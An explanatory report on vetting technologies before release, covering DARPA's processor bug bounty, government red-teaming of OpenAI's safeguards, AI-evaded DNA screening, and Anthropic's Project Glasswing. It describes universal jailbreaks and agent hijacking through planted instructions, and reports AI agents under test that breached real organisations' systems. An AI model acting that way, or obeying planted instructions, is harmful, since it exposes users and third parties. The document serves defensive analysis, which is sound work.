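# Early security vetting of technologies in development by governments, companies and researchers

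## What early security vetting is

Early security vetting means looking for security weaknesses in a technology before its general release, with help from people outside the developer. Governments, companies and independent researchers share the work, in fields as different as cryptography, life-science research, telecoms and weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the busiest field in 2026.

Computer hardware offers a clear example. In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a programme to build processors that resist common attacks by software. Researchers at SRI International, a non-profit institute, and elsewhere designed them, according to Security Today's *DARPA’s First Bug Bounty Targets Hardware-based Security* (2020). From July to October 2020, while the designs were still in development, DARPA and the security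 company Synack offered outsiders cash to break them. DARPA counted nearly 600 participants, more than 13,000 hours of work and 10 successful attacks. MeriTalk, an outlet that covers government technology, reported seven as critical and three as high in severity. Three repairs were ready and had passed their checks before the contest closed, and the other flaws were left for the programme's last phase. The programme's manager, Keith Rebello, had expected some bugs. In DARPA's *FETT*, a summary of the results, he took the low count as a sign that the defences work against the kinds of attack they target.

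The definition has four parts: an object, a time, a set of people and a purpose. The object is a technology together with whatever protects it, such as a chip, a cipher, a research plan, or an AI model and its filters. The weakness may lie in the technology itself or in another system that the technology makes easier to attack. The time is any point before general release. The people must include some who do not work for the developer, so a company's private testing of its own product does not count, however thorough it is. The purpose is to learn of the weakness early enough for the developer to repair the product, or for a government or another company to prepare its defences. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, gives both reasons for its work with developers: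 it helps governments understand the risks, and it makes the developers' systems stronger.

Governments know things about hostile states and criminals that they cannot share widely, and sometimes have the power to act on what they learn. Companies build most of the technologies being vetted, and a few, like Synack, are paid to test other people's by attacking them. Independent researchers, who work at universities, in non-profit groups or alone, bring skill, and their judgement need not depend on the product's sales.

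### The stages of development

A technology goes through six stages up to its arrival on the open market, and a reviewer has more to examine at each successive stage.

1. Proposal: a written plan or funding application, with an aim and a method.
2. Design: specifications, drawings, algorithms or protocols, which a reviewer can analyse but not run.
3. Prototype: a working version, often partial, which a reviewer can attack.
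4. Finished but unreleased: the complete product with its protections in place, still in the developer's hands.
5. Limited release: the product in use by chosen customers or by trusted partners (organisations that get access before the public, usually so that they can prepare their defences), along with records of that use.
6. General release: the product in anyone's hands, attackers included.

Vetting belongs to the first five. The DARPA contest took place at the prototype stage.

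Real products, especially AI products, don't fit the list neatly because their parts mature at different times. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the protections that OpenAI was building against biological misuse of two forthcoming products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute probed prototype protections, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute probed again, with meetings about once a week. This cycle continued through the release in July of ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the release in August of the model GPT‑5. The same collaboration therefore began as prototype review and ended as testing of products in public use.

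Developers also divide the stages of development differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has three phases (research, internal deployment and external deployment). This report counts a model in internal deployment as finished but unreleased, even though the company's staff already work with it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for an even earlier start, with structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for desirable outputs. The developer produces these documents itself, and they become material for vetting once somebody outside the company can read and question them.

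### Terms

A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example, in its glossary, of research that serves healthcare or energy and could also help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. Export officials often use the term more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military uses. This report uses the wider sense.

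A threat model is a written account of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. DARPA's threat model covered attackers who use software to exploit hardware weaknesses, and it included seven classes of weakness, from memory errors to the injection of an attacker's own code. It did not cover someone who opens the machine and tampers with the chip under a microscope, so the count of ten flaws doesn't indicate how the processors would fare against that kind of attack. AI developers tend to use the term loosely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists their common threat models as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which are harms rather than descriptions of attackers. A tester told only "biological weapons" still needs to know whether to imitate a lone amateur or a trained team with a laboratory,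 because the two require quite different tests.

A red team is a group that attacks a system at its owner's request to find where it fails. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) discusses red teaming alongside safety evaluation. A safety evaluation assesses a system's capabilities, vulnerabilities and likely effects, while a red team looks for ways to break or misuse it. Red teaming overlaps with vetting, but it doesn't count as vetting when the company's own staff do it. Vetting also doesn't require an attack, since an outside expert can vet a design by reading it on paper.

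Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to an AI model to stop harmful use. They include the model's own refusals, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring that can lead to account bans. UK AISI spent much of its time with OpenAI searching for universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting methods that get past the safeguards on many different harmful requests. It also found simpler mistakes, in which a product's configuration let harmful content in or out without triggering the filters. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

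A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. Definitions also vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to particularly capable general-purpose AI, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also includes specialised systems and the agents and robots that developers build on top of them. The choice of definition affects which models a government decides to examine.

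### Vetting and its neighbours

Several other practices look like early security vetting, and the same officials sometimes run more than one of them.

Bug reporting after release is the practice closest to early vetting. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system was built. It then attacked the released version and found two new flaws. Its team first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but later combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it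 fixed the flaws within one business day. The testing was excellent, but the attack on the released product came too late to count as early vetting, and anyone who used the product in those weeks was exposed to flaws that nobody had yet reported. The name of an exercise doesn't determine whether it is early vetting, since DARPA's contest was early vetting even though DARPA called it a bug bounty.

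Certification tests a claim against a fixed standard, and the product passes or fails. Vetting has no fixed list, so reviewers can examine things that a checklist written in advance is unlikely to have contained, such as the particular combination CAISI put together. But two reviews of the same product may examine different things, which makes their results harder to compare than two certificates.

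Early security vetting differs from licensing, under which a developer may not go ahead without permission. Vetting produces findings, but it does not by itself give anyone the power to stop a release. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the reviews of AI models that a US executive order set up in June 2026 are voluntary and stop short of licensing.

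Export controls restrict who abroad may receive a product or the knowledge behind it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on such controls, covers goods including sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics. A laser with no security flaws may need an export licence when a badly insecure toy does not. In investment screening, a government examines who is buying into a company and can block the purchase without examining the product. A vetting report can inform any of these decisions.

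### Security and safety

Security concerns deliberate attackers; safety concerns accidents and malfunctions. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message, m, that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Bob receives a message m′, computes CRC(m′) and compares it with S. If the numbers differ, noise has changed something on the way. The checksum does not stop an attacker, Eve, because she can alter the message, compute a new checksum and send both. To detect her changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key k that only she and Bob hold. Bob checks it in almost the same way, but without k Eve cannot produce the right S for her altered message. Because an attacker can study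 a defence and work around it, a test that only simulates noise will pass a system that Eve can defeat.

A product can be safe but not secure, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues mention a self-driving car that drives well in normal conditions but can be hacked remotely, and a medical AI system that keeps its data secure but gives biased advice. A security failure can also cause a safety failure, as when a hacker takes over the car and crashes it.

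The distinction between safety and security is less clear for AI, partly because people use the words differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "safety" to cover harm from malicious misuse as well as from malfunction, and "security" to mean resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of the source code. Lin and colleagues would count a user who deliberately defeats a chatbot's filters as a security problem. Their usage suits vetting better, because such a user adapts to the defence, as Eve does.

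AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human intervention, are a harder case because they can do what an attacker does when nobody intended an attack. On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of cyber capabilities. The institute found that some of the agents under test had engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Within days, Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Judged by human intent, these incidents are accidents, but to the organisations affected they are intrusions, and ordinary security monitoring caught the activity at UK AISI. It therefore seems right to count them within security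 vetting, although a threat model built around human attackers has no obvious place for them.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) made an early and unusually full case for such reviews in AI. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from universities, AI companies and civil-society groups. It treated AI as a dual-use technology and urged AI researchers to borrow from fields with longer experience of dual-use problems, above all computer security.

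Red teaming was the borrowed practice that the workshop report recommended most confidently. The report called for AI developers to use it extensively, especially on critical systems, but left open whether a red team could find most of the serious flaws or whether AI systems offer too many points of attack. It also did not settle who should run the exercises or what would motivate anyone to run them.

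Workshop participants were much less sure about formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as its specification requires. Engineers had achieved this for some complex software, including the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, but participants doubted that it would carry over to AI. The number of states a proof must cover rises very rapidly as a system grows. Someone must also specify the desired behaviour exactly before anyone can prove it, which is often the difficult part for AI systems. Participants thought verification was more promising for hardware and for limited properties of components such as image classifiers.

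In a pre-publication risk assessment, a researcher would consider what might happen if a new capability became widely available, and decide on that basis how much to release. Of the proposals, this was the most at odds with the habits of AI researchers, who publish nearly everything. Brundage and colleagues stressed that researchers can release more or less detail, from a vague description through pseudocode to a trained model with source code and tutorials. Sharing less means imitators need more skill and computing power, but it also slows honest research. The group's example was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which has obvious uses for fraud. They also warned that companies might cite misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

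They also adopted the computer security practices of telling the affected developer about a flaw privately before publishing it and sharing dangerous findings only among organisations that meet agreed conditions. Attempts to regulate cryptography through export controls had gone badly, and they expected governments to be tempted to repeat the mistake with AI because, like cryptography, it is intangible and useful for almost everything.

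Much of this has since become practice. Outside red teams work with the large AI developers, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that examine its systems from a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Private disclosure is routine, as the CAISI case shows. Risk assessment before release is weaker than what was proposed in 2018. Developers now usually publish a model card, a document on a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, but according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* it tends to appear alongside the model, after the decision to release has been made. OpenAI's account of its work with the two government institutes describes attacks and repairs but no formal verification.

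## Flaws in the technology and weaknesses it exposes elsewhere

A review can find a flaw in the technology itself or an exposed weakness, which is a flaw in another system that the technology makes easier to attack. DARPA's contest revealed flaws in the technology itself. If a new AI model can find holes in a bank's payment software, those holes are exposed weaknesses that existed before anyone trained the model.

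Developers repair flaws in their own products, so CAISI had to tell only OpenAI about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and the repair was quick. A developer that hears of a flaw before release can also postpone the release, which gives it a good deal of control over the deadline for repairing it.

The bank's problem is harder because the AI developer can't edit the payment software and may not know who runs it. Somebody has to warn the supplier, the supplier has to write a patch, and every bank that uses the software has to install it. All of this has to happen before an attacker gets a tool as good as the new model, which could be sooner if a rival developer releases one. Withholding the new model gives them more time, but nobody knows in advance how much.

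### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories screen those orders to avoid supplying the ingredients of a biological weapon. Their screening software generally compares each sequence with a database of sequences known to be dangerous. AI protein-design tools undermine this method because they can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but its function, if the prediction is right, stays much the same.

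*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of four commercial screening systems by a team led from Microsoft. The team used open-source AI to create variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to the systems. There were over 75,000 variants, according to the heise online news article *Study*. Thousands of them raised no alarm.

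The team then worked with the software suppliers on patches that updated the databases and retuned the screening. In a second trial, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to Donlon, who covered the study for the engineering site GlobalSpec. That figure covers only those of the 75,000 variants most likely to keep working as the natural protein does. This is the right group to worry about, since a rewritten toxin that no longer functions is harmless.

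The experiment was run entirely on computers, so it is unclear how the predicted protein variants would behave if somebody made them. The results are good evidence that the software had a blind spot, but much weaker evidence of how many usable weapons it could have missed.

The design tools worked as their makers intended. The weakness was in the screening software. For the toolmakers, this was a weakness exposed elsewhere, but for the screening suppliers it was a flaw in their own product that they could repair. The tools were already public, so nobody could withdraw them, and strictly speaking the study was not early vetting of the tools. The team could still control when the weakness was disclosed, and the patches were in use before the paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by Horvitz, one of the study's authors, describes a stress test done with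 four DNA synthesis companies. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Horvitz, Wheeler, Murphy and colleagues, describes the wider repair effort, which involved people from several sectors.

Even then, the authors did not publish the sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, holds them under tiered access, checking who is asking and for what purpose to decide how much to release.

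Every variant in the test was derived from a protein already listed as dangerous. Even with the patches, screeners would have to learn to predict dangerous synthetic proteins that do not exist yet, a harder problem that an expert raised in comments published by the Science Media Centre, a British body that supplies scientists' reactions to the press.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing attacks that exploit them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it did not think any company's safeguards could yet prevent serious misuse. The programme, called Project Glasswing, started with about 50 organisations that build or maintain software much of the world depends on, and they used the model to search their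 own code for flaws. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of a later Anthropic post, reports that the programme expanded to about 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare.

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

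The most detailed figures concern a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software, code that anyone may read and reuse and that is often maintained by volunteers. The scan first produces a list of candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before any triage. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges its severity and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic also sends many findings to maintainers without this outside check, sometimes at their request. Maintainers decide whether to write a patch, which users can install when they choose.

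Coopersmith (2026) copied the early totals to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) published the later totals on the dashboard.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
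| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

(The May candidates came from Mythos Preview alone, while the November count includes other Claude models.)

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of open reports tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they produced about three patches a day. At that rate, clearing the open reports would take almost four years even if no more arrived. This estimate is crude. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true number of patches is probably higher. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 were sent without outside review and may include false alarms, and maintainers will reasonably decline to fix some genuine bugs that no attacker can reach. However, a patch protects only the users who install it, and the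 dashboard can't count them.

Human labour slows the process at several points. The outside firms had examined 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94.2% of them, but only 1,862 findings had been sent to maintainers through this route. In May, serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code move much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks.

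In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard with the ledger of individual findings published alongside it. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. About five months into the project, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger listed 202, a difference he could not reconcile. He also found that Claude overrates severity. Of the findings graded by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades and the maintainers put 51.3% there. The outside firms had found something similar in May, when 62.4% of the findings that Mythos had graded high or critical kept that status after review. If the Glasswing partners relied on the model's own grades, their total of 10,000 serious flaws is probably too high as well.

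The flaws are nonetheless real. Mythos found one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. The maintainers have since patched it.

### The head-start argument

Showing a dangerous technology to defenders first is meant to give them time to prepare before attackers get it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says Glasswing's purpose is to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models become generally available or reach malicious actors.

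1. The reviewers learn of the weakness before attackers do.
2. Defenders can do something useful in the time gained.
3. Attackers do not catch up in the meantime.
4. The people who know early do not leak what they know.

Reviewers can seldom be sure that they are first. Anyone with a computer and the right skills could have tried the protein-design tools against a screening database before Microsoft did. There is direct evidence that other people found some of the same software flaws, because Garrity counted 18 ledger entries that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those discoverers were evidently friendly, but hostile ones could have found the flaws too. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the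 details. He gives no comparison to support the denial, and Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests otherwise, although Mozilla compared two Claude models, not Claude with its rivals. Anthropic concedes that public models already find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos is better at finding the most sophisticated ones. The first premise looks sound for the sophisticated flaws and doubtful for the easy ones.

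Whether defenders can use the time depends mostly on how many people must act. The DNA team needed changes to only a handful of screening systems, and DNA synthesis is a choke point because a digital design must go through it to become a physical molecule. One patch therefore protects against every customer of the companies that install it, though it does nothing at a company that doesn't screen. Mozilla was in an equally good position because its own engineers could fix its browser. The open-source effort had to persuade 680 separate projects, many of them short of staff, and the results above show how slow that was. I expect most future software cases to look more like the open-source effort than like Firefox.

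 A head start of a few months is worth far more to Mozilla than to a volunteer with a queue of unread reports.

A 2024 proposal by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes two ways the third premise can hold: attackers may be unaware that a capability exists, or they may know of it but lack access to a system that has it. The DNA team relied on attackers being unaware, because the tools were public, while Anthropic relied on their lack of access, because it had publicly announced what Mythos could do. A lead based on access shrinks as other developers catch up. By the time of Anthropic's May update, OpenAI had its own restricted programme, Daybreak, with a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to the technology site The Next Web. By June, Anthropic had made a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, generally available, with safeguards that block cyber work an attacker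 could also use. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would be a flaw in the technology, and the damage it could do would depend on how many of the weaknesses exposed elsewhere were still unpatched.

Attackers also need time to turn knowledge into harm, and they need far more of it in biology than in software. Someone with a sequence that evades screening still has to make the protein and test whether it works. Hackers can now use AI to write an attack on a newly discovered software flaw within minutes, and the security firm Mandiant found in March 2026 that patches arrived an average of seven days after attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

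Each defender who is told about a flaw is another person who might leak it, or whose computer a spy might break into. The DNA group was fairly small and kept control of its most sensitive material after publication. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200, and the open-source work added six security firms and the maintainers of 680 projects, though each maintainer needs to see only the flaws in their own code. Anthropic limits what its public ledger reveals by listing each unpublished finding as a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the finding's text. Nobody can practically work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had recorded the same finding earlier.

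Fixing a flaw in open-source code also reveals it, because the patch is public and a skilled reader can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could turn flaws that are known but not yet widely patched into working attacks, and found that it could. Users who are slow to update are therefore in more danger after a patch comes out than before.

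These doubts weaken the head-start argument but don't defeat it, because each patch protects the users who install it even if other flaws remain. If Mythos had been released to everyone in April, the same maintainers would have had the same backlog, and attackers would have had the model too. A stronger objection is that organizations without early access, such as small hospitals, benefit only if their suppliers fix the flaws and the organizations install the patches. Anthropic tried to narrow that gap in August 2026 by building Mythos 5 into security products that return a suggested patch or an alert without letting users query the model directly. It also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

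Anthropic has followed the industry's custom of publishing a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the target to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, or to the release of a patch if that is earlier. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for an extension, and Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with them before it sends a project large numbers of findings. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws soon, but otherwise they risk telling attackers about flaws that exhausted volunteers haven't fixed.

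### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

In both cases the discoverers chose whom to warn. That worked well enough because Microsoft's team could identify the screening companies and Anthropic had the money to hire security firms. A university group with an equally worrying finding might not know whom to contact. IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a permanent channel for such warnings. It adapts the computer security practice of reporting flaws privately, but these reports would describe capabilities, such as a model's ability to break into industrial control systems, and the people who need to receive them may have little connection to the developer.

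The plan has three roles. Finders discover the capability; they may be the developer's own staff, hired testers, government evaluators or independent researchers. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, receives their reports, sorts them by urgency and passes them on to defenders, who take action. A cybersecurity agency might respond to attacks on the power grid, for example, and DNA synthesis companies to a biological threat. IAPS wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen AI developers' duty to report, while letting everyone else report voluntarily. It also wanted a common scale of urgency, so that companies would know what to report and officials would know which reports needed an immediate response.

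In the first worked example, a developer discovers partway through a training run that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian agency for cyber defence. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its protection against theft. Over the next year, agencies and the developer use the model to find weaknesses in infrastructure and get them patched. A hostile state then builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little.

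In the second example, a new version of an AI biodesign tool produces designs for viruses that are much more likely to work. Academic researchers discover this while red teaming the tool before release. They tell the company, which may be legally required to inform the coordinator. If the company doesn't report it, the researchers can do so through a whistleblower channel. A working group under the defence or health department checks the finding in a secure laboratory. Officials may then ask the developer to restrict who can use the tool, and work with DNA companies on screening that doesn't depend on resemblance to known pathogens. The tool might also help design vaccines. IAPS supposes that a much wider set of people could build something similar within 6 to 12 months, so defenders have limited time, as in the first example.

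Both examples came close to happening. The cyber example closely resembles Glasswing, with a government office as intermediary. Its good outcome depends on patching the most important systems within a year, which the dashboard figures give reason to doubt. In the biological example, the remedy is better screening, which Wittmann and colleagues partly delivered without a coordinator.

IAPS acknowledged that people might not report what they find. Companies fear leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations, and a tester whose model produces classified nuclear information may have committed a crime by receiving it. The coordinator would also need enough staff to handle the reports, and strong security because spies would want to read them. IAPS limited the plan to American companies and American law, so a finding made in Britain or China would have to be reported another way.

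### The clearinghouse and Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that took up some of these ideas. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and willing companies. The clearinghouse was to stop different groups from scanning the same software, check reported vulnerabilities, find new ones, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches. In line with the head-start argument, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) interprets the aim as fixing flaws before malicious actors learn of them.

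The government launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse had already begun taking in vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers and named no participating companies. Reports arrive through VINCE, a vulnerability-reporting platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws matter most and work on fixes, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Officials said they would use Mythos to search for flaws, a month after the administration had forced Anthropic to take the model offline. They were still building a system for sending out the findings without leaks.

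SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as mainly a means of coordination. It cannot order anyone to fix vulnerabilities, which limits what it can do about the patching bottleneck, but it could still help. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that checking reports and removing duplicates before they reach maintainers would be valuable. The government also knows which industries hostile states are targeting, and can tell a supplier which of 50 patches to write first.

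Moussouris doubts that the office handling the reports has enough analysts, and warns that reports could wait weeks or months. She also objects to storing them together, because a spy looking for unpatched flaws could try a single database instead of having to break into more than a thousand projects and companies. This bears on the fourth premise of the head-start argument, because a clearinghouse may speed up repair, but a leak from it would be far worse than a leak from any one maintainer. Dan Lorenc of the software security firm Chainguard expects most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maintainers first, and to turn to Gold Eagle when a flaw needs national coordination. If he is right, the database will be smaller than officials intend, but it will hold the flaws that attackers most want.

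Companies have legal reasons to hesitate before sharing vulnerabilities. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting its vulnerabilities. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain information about cyber threats, and a White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be in serious difficulty without it. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives approved an extension in September that runs only to 11 December. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether the law, even while in force, covers everything they would do through Gold Eagle.

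Gold Eagle coordinates reports of flaws in particular pieces of software, while IAPS wanted reports of what a model can do, early enough for defenders to prepare before anyone has listed the flaws. A separate part of the June order is closer to the IAPS plan. It calls for a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the NSA uses to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. A developer that does so gives officials roughly the warning that IAPS had in mind, but the order makes this voluntary, and IAPS wanted reporting to be mandatory.

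The order's clearinghouse and model tests are also limited to cybersecurity. The order has no counterpart to Gold Eagle for DNA screening, so a researcher who discovered another way around that screening would have to track down the screening companies one by one.

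## How early a weakness can be found

Reporting a weakness sooner gives everyone else more time to deal with it. The volunteers who maintain open-source software would have coped far better with a year's warning than with 21 reports a day. The argument for searching as early as possible has three premises.

1. A reviewer can see weaknesses while a technology is still in development.
2. Repair costs less then than it will later.
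3. Nobody can take back certain releases, so a warning that comes afterwards comes too late.

Each of these claims is true of only some technologies, so the best time for a review is not always when the idea is first proposed. There is also less evidence on repair costs than engineers tend to assume.

### What a reviewer can see early

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, set out the best-known objection to early control in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Scholars call it the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change or stop it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him as saying, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the effects are obvious, changing course is slow and expensive.

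The harm is hard to foresee partly because a young technology keeps changing. Its effects also appear only when people build it into products, sell it widely and come to rely on it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains. That reliance also makes the technology hard to change later. Other technologies are built around a successful one until changing it means changing them too, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

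Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. They also question his view that politicians impose control from outside, since researchers within a project help shape that control too. Early vetting mostly works from within, where a reviewer can persuade an engineer to change a design in its second month without a law or proof that society will suffer otherwise.

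Collingridge was writing about broad social consequences, and Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle among his case studies. A security weakness is often much narrower. An engineer who reads a radio's specification can see that it sends messages unencrypted without knowing what people will eventually use it for. Before the hackers in DARPA's processor contest touched the prototypes, they had seven known classes of weakness to look for.

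His objection applies more strongly to exposed weaknesses, because these depend on other people's systems, some of which may not exist yet. Nobody could have listed the bugs Claude Mythos Preview would find in Firefox from its training plan. Reviewers should therefore expect to find flaws in the technology itself well before they can say which weaknesses it will expose in other systems.

Governments often rate a technology's maturity by its readiness level, on a scale from 1 to 9 that began at NASA, the US space agency. At level 1, scientists have observed a basic principle. At level 3 they have an experimental proof of concept, at level 6 engineers have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in actual use. Because the scale measures whether a technology works, a system can reach level 9 without anyone having tried to break into it.

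In early 2025 the British government paid for a study, *Securing converged technologies* (Dwyer and Brough, 2025), which asked experts which combinations of technologies would matter for cyber security over the next 10 to 15 years. Dwyer and Brough interviewed 16 experts, mostly in cyber security, and held a workshop with four more. The experts struggled with the question. They kept to technologies that NATO and the European Union had already listed as important, and none of them named a combination of three or more. They advised concentrating on higher readiness levels, because many effects on cyber security become identifiable only when a technology is close to deployment. They thought academic research alone was often too basic to show these effects.

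This is fairly weak evidence about vetting. Nearly all of the participants came from the researchers' own network, and Dwyer and Brough say nobody should generalise from them. The participants also faced a harder question than a reviewer does, since naming the important technologies of 2040 takes more foresight than finding a flaw in a particular chip design. Still, they were right to distrust their own foresight. Some doubted that AI would help attackers much, and one expected it to favour defenders for the next five or ten years, although five mentioned its potential for finding vulnerabilities. Little more than a year later, Anthropic was withholding a model from the public because of what attackers could do with it.

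The same interviews contain an argument against waiting. One participant described start-ups that build their core features first, with little attention to security, and try to close the gaps in the third, fourth or fifth year. By then the product may be a medical device already implanted in a patient. Another participant wanted policymakers to go back to basics, such as sound authentication and designs that are secure from the start. A reviewer can check for those at almost any readiness level, because missing encryption is a weakness almost regardless of how the technology develops.

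### What early repair saves

The belief that errors become more expensive to fix over time owes most to Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm used data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs to plot the cost of fixing an error against the project phase in which it was fixed. The cost rose about a hundredfold on large projects before the software reached the customer, and less steeply on small ones. The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work, so changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

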